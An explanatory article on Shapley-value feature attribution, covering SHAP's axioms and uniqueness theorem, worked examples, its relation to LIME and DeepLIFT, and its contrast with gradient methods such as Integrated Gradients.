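# SHAP and Shapley-value feature attribution: the unified framework, its approximations, and its disagreements with gradient-based explanations

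## How a Shapley value divides up a prediction

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a method for explaining a single prediction of a machine-learning model. It gives every input a positive or negative number, and the numbers add up to the difference between the prediction and a reference prediction. Such a list of numbers is usually called an attribution. Lloyd Shapley proposed the rule behind SHAP in 1953 in cooperative game theory, which studies how players who earn something together might divide it. Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko brought the rule into machine learning in papers of 2010 and 2014. Wide adoption came after Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) gave SHAP its name, according to Biecek and Burzykowski's textbook chapter *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions*.

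Some critics doubt that Shapley values explain predictions at all, and a rival family of explanations uses the model's gradients instead. Much of the disagreement is about one calculation, which is easy to do by hand for two inputs.

### From a model to a game

Here, a model is a function that takes some inputs and returns one number, such as a price, a probability or a risk score. A feature is one of those inputs, such as the floor area of a flat. A token is a word or piece of a word, the unit of text that a language model processes. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines a language model as one that estimates how probable a token, or a run of tokens, is within a longer sequence. An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token inside the model, and training tends to give similar items similar lists. A logit is the model's raw score for one possible answer, before a further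 step turns the scores into probabilities. A gradient is the list of rates at which the output changes when each input number changes by a tiny amount. A language model returns a score for every token that could come next, so anyone computing an attribution first has to choose one number to explain, such as the logit of a particular next token.

Molnar's textbook chapter *Shapley Values* starts with a model that predicts flat prices. For a flat of 50 square metres on the second floor, with a park nearby and a ban on cats, the model predicts €300,000, while the average prediction over all the flats in the data is €310,000. The task is to divide the €10,000 difference among the four features. One possible answer is that the park added €30,000, the floor area added €10,000, the second floor made no difference and the cat ban took off €50,000. These amounts add up correctly, but so do infinitely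 many other combinations, so we need a reason to prefer one.

A linear model's prediction is easy to divide among its features. Each feature contributes its weight times the difference between its value and its average value, and these contributions sum to the prediction minus the average prediction. This is harder when features interact, because a feature's contribution then depends on which other features have already been included. For example, if the model lowers its prediction more for a cat ban when the flat is near a park, the ban's contribution depends on whether the park has already been included.

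In game-theoretic terms, the features are the players, and a coalition, S, is a subset of the features that counts as present while the rest count as absent. The value function, v(S), gives the model's output when only the features in S are present. Most models cannot run on an input with missing values, so the absent features need substitute values. A common default is to take these from background data, a sample of other inputs. The analyst keeps the present features as they are, copies the absent ones from a background row, runs the model on the combined input, and averages the output over many rows. Other ways of filling in the absent features can change the attribution considerably, but the rule for dividing up the output stays the same.

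In the flat example, one coalition consists of park and floor area. The computation keeps the original flat's values for those two features and copies the rest from a donor flat, which is on the first floor and allows cats. The model predicts a price of €320,000 for this hybrid. Restoring the cat ban lowers the prediction to €310,000, so the ban contributes −€10,000 for this coalition and donor. Averaging over more donors gives a steadier estimate.

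The cat ban can join eight different coalitions of the other three features, and each yields its own difference. The Shapley value is a weighted average of them all. For feature i among n features, where N is the set of all of them, it is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S.

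The factorials count the orders in which features can arrive one at a time. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham read the formula this way in their lecture slides, *The Shapley Value*. The members of S can arrive before i in |S|! different orders, the remaining features can arrive after it in (n − |S| − 1)! orders, and there are n! orders altogether. So the formula averages the change in v when feature i joins over all the orders in which the features could join.

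With three features, the empty coalition gets weight 1/3, the two coalitions of one feature get 1/6 each, and the coalition of two gets 1/3, so each size has a total weight of 1/3. In general, with n features, every size of coalition, from none of the other features to all of them, has a total weight of 1/n. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described the value as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". Forming a coalition "at random" here amounts to first drawing its size, with all sizes equally likely, and then drawing a coalition of that size.

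### Fever and cough

Lundberg and Lee's paper contains an example small enough to work through completely. A model returns a sickness score from two symptoms. The score is 0 with neither symptom, 5 with fever alone or cough alone, and 2 with both. A patient has both, so the score to explain is 2, and an absent symptom simply means a patient without it. (In terms of background data, the sample consists of one healthy person.) There are only two orders:

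| Order of joining | Fever adds | Cough adds |
|---|---|---|
| Fever, then cough | +5 | −3 |
| Cough, then fever | −3 | +5 |
| Average | +1 | +1 |

Each symptom gets +1, and the two shares sum to the score of 2.

Fever alone would raise a healthy person's score by 5. A doctor might instead want to know how the score would change if this patient's fever went away, which is the −3 with its sign reversed, a rise from 2 to 5. The +1 is neither of these effects. "Contribution" has several meanings, which coincide in a linear model but differ when features interact, and the Shapley value is an average over them. A model that simply added one point per symptom would also give +1 and +1, although in that model removing the fever would lower the score by one.

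*Shapley Values* warns against reading a feature's Shapley value as the change in prediction that would result from retraining the model without that feature. A positive Shapley value also does not imply that increasing the feature would raise the prediction, which is closer to what a gradient measures.

Shapley values also depend on the reference data. Suppose the background data held four patients instead: one with neither symptom, one with only fever, one with only cough, and one with both. The average score, v of the empty coalition, is now 3. With fever present and cough filled in from the sample, the score averages 3.5, and it averages the same with cough present and fever filled in. Fever now adds 0.5 if it joins first and −1.5 if it joins last, so its Shapley value is −0.5. The sign has flipped, although the model and the patient are the same as before. The two attributions are consistent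 because one explains why the patient scores higher than a healthy person and the other explains why the patient scores lower than this sample's average. An attribution such as "fever: +1" is therefore incomplete without its reference.

### The axioms

Shapley justified averaging over orders, rather than using something simpler, by writing down axioms that a reasonable division should satisfy and showing that only one rule satisfies them all. Textbooks usually give four axioms. The sickness score, again with the healthy person as the reference, shows what each one excludes.

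Efficiency requires the shares to sum to the output with all features present minus the output with none. The literature on explaining models often calls this requirement completeness. It rules out crediting each feature with what it adds when it joins last, because −3 and −3 sum to −6 and the amount to divide is 2. It also rules out crediting each feature with what it adds when it joins first, because those amounts sum to 10. Jackson and colleagues give a starker example, in which a project is worth 1 if everybody takes part and 0 if anybody stays away, so every member can truthfully claim to be responsible for the whole.

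Symmetry requires equal shares for two features that add the same amount to every coalition containing neither of them. Without this requirement, one could always add fever before cough and assign them +5 and −3. These shares sum to 2, but they differ even though the two symptoms are interchangeable in the model.

The null player axiom (often called the "dummy" axiom) gives zero to a feature that never changes the output, whatever coalition it joins. This rules out an equal split among all features. If the patient's record also included shoe size, which the model ignores, an equal split would credit shoe size with two thirds of a point.

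Additivity, a less obvious axiom, requires that if a game is the sum of two games, each player's share is the sum of its shares in the two. A rule that ignores null players and splits the total equally among everybody else satisfies the other three axioms but violates this one. If one score adds 4 points for fever and another adds 2 points for cough, the rule gives fever 4 and cough 2 when applied to each score separately, but gives them 3 each when applied to the combined score of 6. Additivity is also useful in practice. A random forest averages the outputs of many decision trees, so one can compute Shapley values for each tree and average those.

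Shapley's original 1953 list had three axioms, according to Sobolev's *Shapley value*. Its efficiency axiom says that if the players outside a group add nothing to any coalition, the group's members divide exactly what the group is worth. This implies that null players receive zero, so the three axioms have the same content as the list of four.

Shapley proved in 1953 that the weighted average above is the only rule that satisfies these axioms. The sickness score illustrates why. It is the sum of three simpler games: 5 points if fever is present, 5 points if cough is present, and −8 points if both are (5 + 5 − 8 = 2). In the fever game, cough is a null player, so fever must get all 5 points. Likewise, cough must get all 5 in the cough game. In the third game, the two symptoms are interchangeable, so symmetry and efficiency require that each get −4. By additivity, each symptom's total must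 then be 5 − 4 = 1. Every game can be broken into pieces of this kind, one for each possible group of players, and the general proof works the same way. The decomposition also shows that the Shapley value divides an interaction equally among the features that take part in it.

One possible objection to additivity is that it relates shares across different games, while someone explaining a single prediction has only one game and may not care about others. Neyman (1989) partly answers this in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* by proving that the axioms determine the shares even when imposed only on that game, the smaller games within it, and the games built from these by adding and subtracting. The other games can all come from the same model and patient.

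*Advances in Value Theory* (Hart, 1990) describes another way to derive Shapley values, found by Hart and Mas-Colell. It assigns each game a single number, called its potential, and gives each player the amount by which the potential drops when that player leaves. Requiring these amounts to sum to the total being divided determines the potential and makes the amounts equal to the Shapley values. For fever alone, or cough alone, the potential is 5. For both it must be 6, since (6 − 5) + (6 − 5) = 2, the total to divide, so each symptom again gets 1.

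H. Peyton Young gave a different characterization in 1985, and it has mattered more for SHAP. He kept efficiency and symmetry but replaced additivity and the null player axiom with monotonicity, which requires that a player's share not fall if the game changes so that the player's contribution to every coalition rises or stays the same. Again, only the Shapley value satisfies all the axioms. Suppose a hospital retrains the sickness model and the score for both symptoms becomes 4 instead of 2. Fever still adds 5 when it joins first, but it now adds −1 instead of −3 when it joins last. Its Shapley value rises from 1 to 2, whereas a rule that lowered fever's share would be hard to defend as a measure of contribution. Consistency, one of the three properties on which Lundberg and Lee base SHAP, is this condition stated for models.

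Hart points out that it is enough to require an apparently weaker condition, namely that a player's share depend only on that player's own marginal contributions. He calls it surprising that additivity then follows. The proof still needs symmetry, because the fixed order that gives fever +5 and cough −3 also satisfies efficiency and Young's monotonicity, and only symmetry excludes it.

These theorems all take v as given, so they single out one way to divide up a game but don't determine which game represents a prediction. It may also matter that Shapley was addressing a different problem. Maschler, Solan and Zamir, in *The Shapley value*, put his original question as "How much would a player be willing to pay for participating in a game?" That question concerns prospects before play begins, whereas an explanation starts from an output the model has already produced. The mathematics is the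 same either way, but the axioms may be less compelling as requirements for an explanation than for a payment.

### The cost

The formula needs v for every coalition, and n features have 2ⁿ coalitions. The flat's four features have 16 coalitions, while 20 features have 1,048,576. If each value of v is an average over 100 background rows, explaining a single prediction with 20 features takes about 105 million runs of the model. A passage of 100 tokens, a short paragraph, has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ coalitions. At a million coalitions per second, a computer would take about 40 quadrillion years to evaluate them all.

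Except for small problems and models whose structure permits a shortcut, analysts estimate Shapley values instead of computing them exactly. The sampling method of Štrumbelj and Kononenko follows from treating the Shapley value as an average over orders of the features. It draws a random order and a random background row, then builds two inputs. The first takes feature i and everything before it in the order from the case being explained, and everything after it from the background row. The second differs only in taking feature i from the background row too. The method runs the model on both inputs, records the difference, and averages over many draws. Fewer draws make the estimate noisier, and Molnar knows of no good rule of thumb for how many are enough. With 1,000 draws for each of 100 tokens, explaining one number from a language model would take 200,000 runs of the model.

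## The case for one framework

By 2016 researchers had several ways to explain a single prediction. Some fitted a simple model to the complex one, some passed scores backwards through a neural network, and three groups were already using Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee defined a class of explanations that covers six of these methods, and proved that within this class only the Shapley value has three properties most users would want.

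### Explanations as small models

A very simple model, such as a sum of two terms, is its own best explanation. For a complex model f, Lundberg and Lee propose a second model g, the explanation model, which is easy to read and approximates f around the one input of interest. The inputs of g are switches. The switch z′ᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent, and a mapping turns every setting of the switches back into an input that f can process. An additive feature attribution method is any method whose explanation model has the form

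g(z′) = φ₀ + Σ φᵢ z′ᵢ

where the sum runs over all M features. The constant φ₀ is g's output with every switch off, and φᵢ is the amount that switching on feature i adds, whatever the positions of the other switches. A setting of the switches is simply a coalition, and f's output for that setting is v(S). For the patient with fever and cough, compared with a healthy person, the Shapley values give g = 0 + 1 × fever + 1 × cough.

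LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, fits the definition exactly. It switches features on and off at random, runs f on the resulting samples, and fits a linear regression to the outputs, giving more weight to samples close to the original input and penalizing complexity. Switching a feature off removes a word from a text, or replaces a "superpixel" (a patch of neighbouring pixels) in an image with an average of its surroundings.

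DeepLIFT explains a neural network's output by comparing it with the output for a reference input, which the user chooses to represent an uninformative case. The method passes the difference between the two outputs back through the layers until each input has a share. The shares sum to that difference by design, so setting φ₀ to the reference output gives the additive form. Layer-wise relevance propagation also passes scores backwards, and DeepLIFT's designers had already noted that it is equivalent to DeepLIFT with every neuron's reference activation set to zero.

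The other three methods start from the Shapley formula. Shapley regression values, which Lipovetsky and Conklin designed for linear models with correlated inputs, require retraining the model on every subset of the features. Shapley sampling values, by Štrumbelj and Kononenko, avoid retraining by filling in absent features from the training data. Quantitative Input Influence, by Datta, Sen and Zick, is a broader framework for measuring how inputs affect an output, and it includes nearly the same sampling procedure.

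The unification was therefore new mainly for LIME, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation. It is also loose at this stage, because anyone can write a constant and a list of numbers in the form of g. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of such methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) also include Integrated Gradients, although it works by adding up gradients between a baseline and the input. They point out that the methods differ in how they compute the coefficients. The shared form doesn't determine that choice, so a tighter unification has to come from the theorem.

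### Three properties and one solution

The first property, local accuracy, requires g to return the model's output, f(x), when the switches are set as in the original input. This means that φ₀ plus the attributions must equal f(x), a requirement also called completeness.

Missingness requires φᵢ = 0 if feature i was absent from the original input, such as a test the patient did not take. It differs from the null player axiom, which concerns a feature that is present but has no effect, such as the patient's shoe size. All six methods satisfy missingness.

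Consistency compares two models, f and f′. Write f_x(z′) for the output of f at the switch setting z′, and z′ \ i for the same setting with feature i switched off. If

f′_x(z′) − f′_x(z′ \ i) ≥ f_x(z′) − f_x(z′ \ i)

for every setting z′, then feature i's attribution under f′ must be at least as large as under f. In the earlier example of the retrained sickness model, fever's contribution stayed the same or rose in every coalition, so consistency forbids lowering its share.

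Theorem 1 of the paper states that, for a given way of mapping on/off feature switches to model inputs, only one additive explanation has all three properties, and its coefficients are the Shapley values. The proof uses Young's 1985 result. The players are the features present in the original input, and a coalition's value is the model's output for that coalition minus its output with everything switched off. Local accuracy then becomes efficiency, consistency becomes Young's monotonicity, and missingness assigns zero to the features that are not players. David van Batenburg's 2025 bachelor's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, works through this translation in full, which Lundberg and Lee did not do.

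Young also needed symmetry. Lundberg and Lee claimed in their supplementary material that consistency implies it, but this is false because a rule that credits features in a fixed order can satisfy Young's other axioms without being symmetric. Van Batenburg gives the example of a two-feature model that returns 0 with neither feature, 1 with either one alone and 3 with both. If the features are removed in a fixed order and each is credited with the drop it causes, the first gets 3 − 1 = 2 and the second gets 1 − 0 = 1, although the two are interchangeable in the model. This rule satisfies local accuracy, missingness and consistency, but the Shapley values are 1.5 each. The supplementary proof fails because one step swaps the two features, which is valid only if symmetry already holds.

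The formula printed in the theorem is also wrong, because its weights do not match the sum in which they appear. In van Batenburg's example of two present features and one absent feature, it gives attributions that sum to 1 instead of 2. The corrected theorem uses the standard Shapley formula, adds symmetry to the list of properties, and applies symmetry and consistency only to the features present in the original input.

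None of this does much damage to SHAP. Adding symmetry as an axiom is easy to justify, because few people would defend crediting features according to an arbitrary order. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), the forerunner of the 2017 paper, correctly listed symmetry among its axioms, but the omission has since spread. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) treats symmetry as an additional benefit and names efficiency, monotonicity and the null player condition (which it calls "missingness") as sufficient. Those three are not sufficient, since the fixed-order rule satisfies all of them. Sarpong and Commey also restate the theorem without symmetry.

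### What follows for LIME and DeepLIFT

If the Shapley values are the only solution, any additive method that returns different values must violate at least one of the properties. Lundberg and Lee concluded that LIME violates local accuracy, consistency or both, because its designers chose the weights and the penalty heuristically.

The sickness score shows the violation. Suppose a LIME-style regression with no penalty is fitted to its four settings, with weight 1 on the patient's own setting, 1/2 on each setting with one symptom removed, and 1/4 on the setting with both removed. The best fit has a constant of 3.56 and a coefficient of −0.33 for each symptom. It therefore predicts 2.89 for this patient, whose score is 2, and gives each symptom a negative attribution where the Shapley value is +1. Lundberg and Lee found different weights that make the same kind of regression return the Shapley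 values, and they based their Kernel SHAP method on them.

Whether the mismatch is a defect depends on what the explanation is for. One conference reviewer of Lundberg and Lee's submission thought local accuracy "too restrictive". In the example, the LIME-style line misses the patient's own score by 0.89, but it is closer than the Shapley explanation model for someone with fever alone. The model returns 5 for that person, while the LIME-style line predicts 3.22 and the Shapley explanation model predicts 1. Requiring g to match the model exactly for the patient makes it less accurate at this neighbouring point.

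DeepLIFT satisfies local accuracy and missingness, so Lundberg and Lee attributed its departure from the Shapley values to a violation of consistency. If symmetry is also required, the departure could violate symmetry instead. DeepLIFT's designers had again chosen their own rules for passing attribution through nonlinear components, and the maximum function was a known difficulty. Lundberg and Lee proposed replacing these rules with Shapley values computed for each component, a method called Deep SHAP.

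### Linear models

With a linear model f(x) = b + Σ wⱼxⱼ, the Shapley values need no sampling and reduce to the simple division described earlier. Let absent features take their average values, which is what Lundberg and Lee's assumption of independent features amounts to here. When feature j joins a coalition, its term changes from wⱼE[xⱼ] to wⱼxⱼ, where E[xⱼ] is the feature's average, and no other term changes. Its contribution is therefore the same in every coalition, and so is the average over all of them:

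φⱼ = wⱼ(xⱼ − E[xⱼ])

The paper calls this result Linear SHAP and credits Štrumbelj and Kononenko with noting it in 2014. It also sets φ₀ to the intercept b, which is correct only if the terms wⱼE[xⱼ] sum to zero, as they do when every feature is centred on its mean. In general, φ₀ is the mean prediction, b + Σ wⱼE[xⱼ].

Suppose a model prices flats at €100,000 plus €3,000 per square metre, and the average flat has 60 square metres. It prices a 50-square-metre flat at €250,000, and the flat's floor area gets an attribution of −€30,000. Adding this attribution to the mean prediction of €280,000 gives the model's price, whereas adding it to the intercept gives €70,000, which violates local accuracy. *Beyond Demographic Parity* (2023) gives the same coefficients and has them sum to the prediction minus the expected prediction, which requires φ₀ to be the mean.

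Even when a model is already a weighted sum of features that are 0 or 1, the same corollary may not give a present feature its full weight, because it subtracts the feature's average value first. A second reviewer asked Lundberg and Lee before publication why the explanation would not simply be the model itself. If a score adds one point for fever, a feverish patient's fever is credited with +1 against a healthy baseline, but only +0.5 against a sample in which half the patients have fever.

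### Testing the framework on people and digits

Lundberg and Lee also tested whether SHAP agrees with human judgement. They assumed that a good explanation of a model should match the explanations of people who understand it, and recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Thirty people divided the sickness score of 2 between fever and cough. Fifty-two people read a story about three men whose joint earnings depended on the highest number of questions any one of them answered correctly. The men answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly and earned $5 in total, which the participants divided among them.

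In the profit game, the Shapley values depend only on which of the two men with correct answers joins first. If the man with 5 correct answers joins first, he adds $5 and the man with 4 adds nothing. In the opposite order, the man with 4 adds $4 and the man with 5 adds $1. Averaged over both orders, the man with 5 gets $3, the man with 4 gets $2, and the man with no correct answers gets $0. Lundberg and Lee reported that the participants' explanations agreed much better with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT.

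The agreement is weaker support than it looks. The published figure gives only the most common answer in each group, and the two games can't show which rule the participants used. Halving the sickness score gives 1 and 1, and dividing the $5 in proportion to correct answers gives $2.78 and $2.22, or $3 and $2 in whole dollars. Another of Lundberg and Lee's reviewers wrote that the case studies "have been chosen to favor SHAP".

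The same reviewer described a case where intuition might disagree with the Shapley values. A neuron in an image model often returns zero unless its input matches some pattern closely enough. If the match fails, a person might say that no pixel mattered. Suppose one pixel adds 2, another subtracts 2, and the neuron subtracts a further 1 and replaces any negative total with zero. The output is zero with both pixels or neither, but 1 with the first pixel alone, so the Shapley values are +0.5 and −0.5. This mismatch with intuition does not prove the attribution wrong, because the values reflect the fact that the second pixel suppresses a response the first would have produced.

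A match between the participants' answers and SHAP values does not prove that SHAP is right. The participants knew how the score or the profit came about, whereas people usually want an explanation because they do not know how the model works. Their answers are evidence of how people like to share credit once they know the rule, and a story about sharing earnings prompts them to think about fairness.

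*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) argues more generally that a single attribution supports no concrete conclusion about a complex decision function without a guarantee that the function is simple or that the explanation is stable for nearby inputs. For example, the sickness model and the purely additive model are different functions but have the same attribution for this patient.

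The paper's other test checked attributions against the model itself, a small neural network trained on MNIST's images of handwritten digits. Lundberg and Lee used each method to choose 20% of the pixels to mask in an image of an 8 so that the network would classify it as a 3. They measured the change in log odds (the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities) over 20 random images. A version of DeepLIFT revised to approximate Shapley values more closely did better than the original, and they took the results as support for estimating SHAP values more accurately.

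This test is more relevant to what drives the model, because it compares methods by the network's response. But it covers only one network, one pair of digits and 20 images. The methods also explained slightly different quantities. Both versions of DeepLIFT explained a normalised version of the network's last linear layer, while SHAP explained its final output. And because the test scores methods by the effect of masking pixels, it favours methods that also define importance by removing features. A user who cares about small changes to pixels would need a different test.

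### What the theorem leaves open

Like earlier uniqueness results, Theorem 1 takes the value function as given. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values with one value function, the model's average output given the features that are present, and then approximate it with simpler ones. Another analyst could fill in absent features differently and compute Shapley values from the resulting value function, and those values would also satisfy every property.

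Sarpong and Commey illustrate how attributions depend on the baseline with a model that multiplies two inputs, explained at (1, 1). Against a baseline of (0, 0), Shapley values and Integrated Gradients both assign 1/2 to each input. Against a baseline of (1, 0), both methods assign 0 to the first input and 1 to the second, because only the second input differs from the baseline.

The theorem is also limited to additive explanations. A game with M features has 2ᴹ coalition values, while g has only M + 1 coefficients, so g discards most of the information in the game. For the sickness score, g is exact for a patient with both symptoms or neither, but it returns 1 instead of 5 for a patient with only one. The model's most striking behavior is that it deducts 8 points when the symptoms occur together, but g splits this deduction equally between them, so the explanation doesn't show the interaction.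 An explanation could instead report interactions between features, or the smallest set of features that keeps the prediction unchanged. The uniqueness result is not a reason to prefer an additive list to either of these.

### Later frameworks

Three years later, two of SHAP's inventors helped develop a much broader framework. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) showed that 26 existing methods measure the effect of removing features, and that three choices define each method. The first is how to remove a feature, for instance by setting it to zero, blurring part of an image, drawing replacement values from data or training a separate model. The second is which model behaviour to track, such as one prediction, its error or the error over a whole dataset. The third is how to summarise the results for each feature. These choices are independent, and the paper compares more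 than 60 new methods built by combining them in different ways.

In this scheme the Shapley value is one way of summarising, alongside several others. A short companion paper, *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020), states that every removal-based explanation rests on an underlying set function, which is the value function v. The sickness score shows how much can still vary once v is settled. Every row below uses the same four outputs, 0, 5, 5 and 2:

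| Way of summarising | Result for fever |
|---|---|
| Remove fever from the full input | −3 |
| Add fever to the empty input | +5 |
| Average the output over all coalitions with fever | 3.5 |
| Fit the LIME-style regression above | −0.33 |
| Compute the Shapley value | +1 |

The first four results are useful in their own right. Occlusion, for example, removes one feature from the full input, and −3 is exactly the effect its users want to know. Covert and colleagues still favour the Shapley value as a summary, but they have to argue for it because membership in the larger class no longer determines the choice. They draw on game theory to show its advantages over other rules.

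Their framework leaves out most gradient methods, which measure responses to infinitesimal changes rather than removing features. In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022), Han and colleagues show that eight methods of both kinds, including LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion, the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, all approximate the model locally with a simpler function. The methods differ in their neighbourhood, which is the set of inputs where the approximation is supposed to hold, and in their loss, which is how they penalise errors there. For example, a gradient describes the model in a tiny region around the input, while Kernel SHAP uses inputs with whole features switched off.

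This unification comes with a "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no method can be best in every neighbourhood. In the earlier example, the LIME-style line and the Shapley explanation model each fit better at a point where the other fits worse. The practical advice is to choose the method that is most faithful to the model in the neighbourhood of interest. This differs sharply from the 2017 paper, which argued that Theorem 1 gives a strong reason to use SHAP values in all additive methods.

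Sarpong and Commey classify attribution methods by their assumptions. In their taxonomy, an attribution depends on up to five choices: the value function, the reference, the path along which a method adds up gradients, the distribution of perturbed inputs, and the conservation rule that determines which quantity a method passes back through a network. SHAP depends mainly on the value function, Integrated Gradients on the reference and the path, LIME on the perturbations, and layer-wise relevance propagation on the conservation rule. They conclude that there is "no assumption-free feature-attribution method", and propose a ten-item checklist for authors to report with their attributions. Their paper is a narrative survey with no new experiments, so it can explain why two methods may disagree, but not how often the disagreement matters.

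"Unified" has come to mean less than it did in 2017, when Lundberg and Lee offered SHAP as a measure "that other methods approximate". LIME with its own weights solves a different regression exactly, rather than approximating the Shapley values badly. The defensible claim is that many explanation methods draw on the same set of coalition outputs, and that the Shapley value is the only complete, symmetric and consistent way to divide one such set among the features. An analyst who wants a different summary, or who cares about changes too small to count as removing a feature, can reject SHAP's numbers without contradicting the uniqueness theorem.

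## The case for gradients

Analysts who care about small changes to the input can quickly compute how they affect a neural network's output. Training uses backpropagation, a backward pass through the layers that computes how fast the output changes with each number inside the network. Continuing that pass to the input gives the gradient for every feature at once. A backward pass takes about as much computation as a few ordinary runs of the model, however many features there are, whereas the sampling method described earlier takes 200,000 runs for a passage of 100 tokens.

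Gradient×Input, the simplest attribution of this kind, multiplies each feature's value by its gradient:

xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

where ∂f/∂xᵢ is the gradient's entry for feature i. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, call this a reasonable starting point, because in a linear model the gradient is just the feature's weight, and practitioners already inspect weights multiplied by values.

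In a nonlinear model, the gradient describes the function only near one point, so multiplying each input's change by its gradient may give products that don't sum to the change in output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (Sun and Sundararajan, 2011) gives the example of a firm that buys a foreign good and spends the quantity times the price times the exchange rate. The quantity rises from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises from 4 to 90. Multiplying each change by the gradient at the final values gives 18, 82.5 and 30, which sum to 130.5, although spending rose by only 86.

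Gradients can also be zero where a feature matters, a problem called saturation. For example, the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so Gradient×Input assigns x zero attribution, even though x is the only feature and increasing it from 0 raised the output from 0 to 1.

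### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' remedy is to collect gradients all the way from a baseline x′ to the input x. They named the method Integrated Gradients:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. The integral is the average gradient along that line, and the factor in front is the change in feature i from baseline to input. In the saturated example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half, so its average is 1/2. The attribution to x is therefore 2 × 1/2 = 1, which is the whole output.

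In practice, a program averages the gradients at evenly spaced points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the result within 5% of the integral, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a highly nonlinear translation network. The attributions should sum to the difference between the two outputs, so a user can check the sum and add points if it is off. By contrast, a Shapley estimate averages over many random orders of the features, and following each order takes 10,000 runs of the model for an image of 100 × 100 pixels.

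The method has also helped people find faults in models. When Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to a network that screens molecules for drug activity, several atoms in one molecule received identical attributions although they were bonded to different neighbours. A flaw in the architecture had made the network treat those atoms alike. In a network that classifies questions, the attributions revealed that the name "charles" was pushing the prediction towards a yes/no question. These are anecdotes, and other attribution methods might have led to the same discoveries, but they show that attributions can reflect real properties of a model.

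### Three axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues did not trust the existing tests of attributions. If scrambling the pixels with the highest attributions lowers the output, the reason may be that those pixels mattered, or that the network was never trained on such strange images. The researchers turned to axioms instead, and their argument depends mostly on three of them.

- Completeness is the familiar requirement that the attributions sum to the difference in output, here f(x) − f(x′).
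- Sensitivity requires a nonzero attribution for a feature if the input and the baseline differ only in that feature and the outputs differ.
- Implementation invariance requires identical attributions for two networks that return the same output for every input.

Gradient×Input violates completeness and sensitivity, as the examples above show, but Integrated Gradients satisfies both, as well as the third axiom, implementation invariance. Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, since adding up a function's slopes along a path gives its total change. Implementation invariance holds because the gradient depends only on the function.

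DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation violate implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues compare two networks:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The functions f and g subtract 1 at different steps but always return the same output. At the input (3, 1), both return 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), DeepLIFT assigns 1.5 and −0.5 to the two features for f, but 2 and −1 for g. Integrated Gradients assigns 1.5 and −0.5 for both. DeepLIFT replaces gradients with slopes over a finite change, which do not obey the chain rule, so its result depends on the intermediate steps.

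Shapley values also pass this test because they depend only on the model's outputs. With a single baseline, they satisfy completeness and sensitivity too. The three axioms therefore count against the older propagation methods, but choosing between Integrated Gradients and Shapley values requires another criterion.

### Features in infinitely small pieces

Integrated Gradients is closely related to SHAP because it applies the Aumann-Shapley value to a model. In 1974 Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley extended the Shapley value to games with a continuum of infinitely small players, and economists have since used this extension to share costs.

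An ordinary Shapley calculation moves a feature from its baseline value to its actual value in one jump. To explain the link, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, split this move into m equal steps and treat each step as a separate player. A feature's attribution is then the sum of the Shapley values of its steps.

For the function x₁² × x₂, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), x₁'s share with m steps per feature is 2/3 − 1/(6m). One step gives the ordinary Shapley value of 1/2, two steps give 7/12, and ten give 0.65. As the steps become smaller, the share approaches 2/3, the exact value Integrated Gradients assigns to x₁.

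The straight line comes from the law of large numbers. When each feature consists of very many pieces, a random coalition almost always contains about the same proportion of every feature, just as a large random sample resembles its population. *A New Baseline Assumption of Integated Gradients Based on Shaply value* (2023) calls this a "perfect sampling" of the players. Adding pieces in random order therefore moves all the features towards the input at nearly the same pace, along the straight line that Integrated Gradients follows.

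### Where the two methods part

Three small functions show when this difference matters. Each starts from a baseline of zero and returns 1 at the input given.

| Function and input | Gradient×Input | Integrated Gradients | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ × x₂ at (1, 1) | 1 and 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| x₁² × x₂ at (1, 1) | 2 and 1 | 2/3 and 1/3 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 1/2 and 1/2 |

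The Shapley column is the same throughout because each function returns 0 unless both features are present. Whichever feature joins first adds nothing, and the second adds 1.

For x₁ × x₂, the gradient for x₁ is x₂, which equals α at the point (α, α) on the line and averages 1/2. The gradient for x₂ also averages 1/2. For x₁² × x₂, the gradients are 2x₁x₂ and x₁², or 2α² and α² on the line, and these average 2/3 and 1/3. For the minimum, the line runs through the points (α, 3α), where x₁ is the smaller number. Raising x₁ raises the output, while raising x₂ has no effect on it, so x₁ gets all the attribution.

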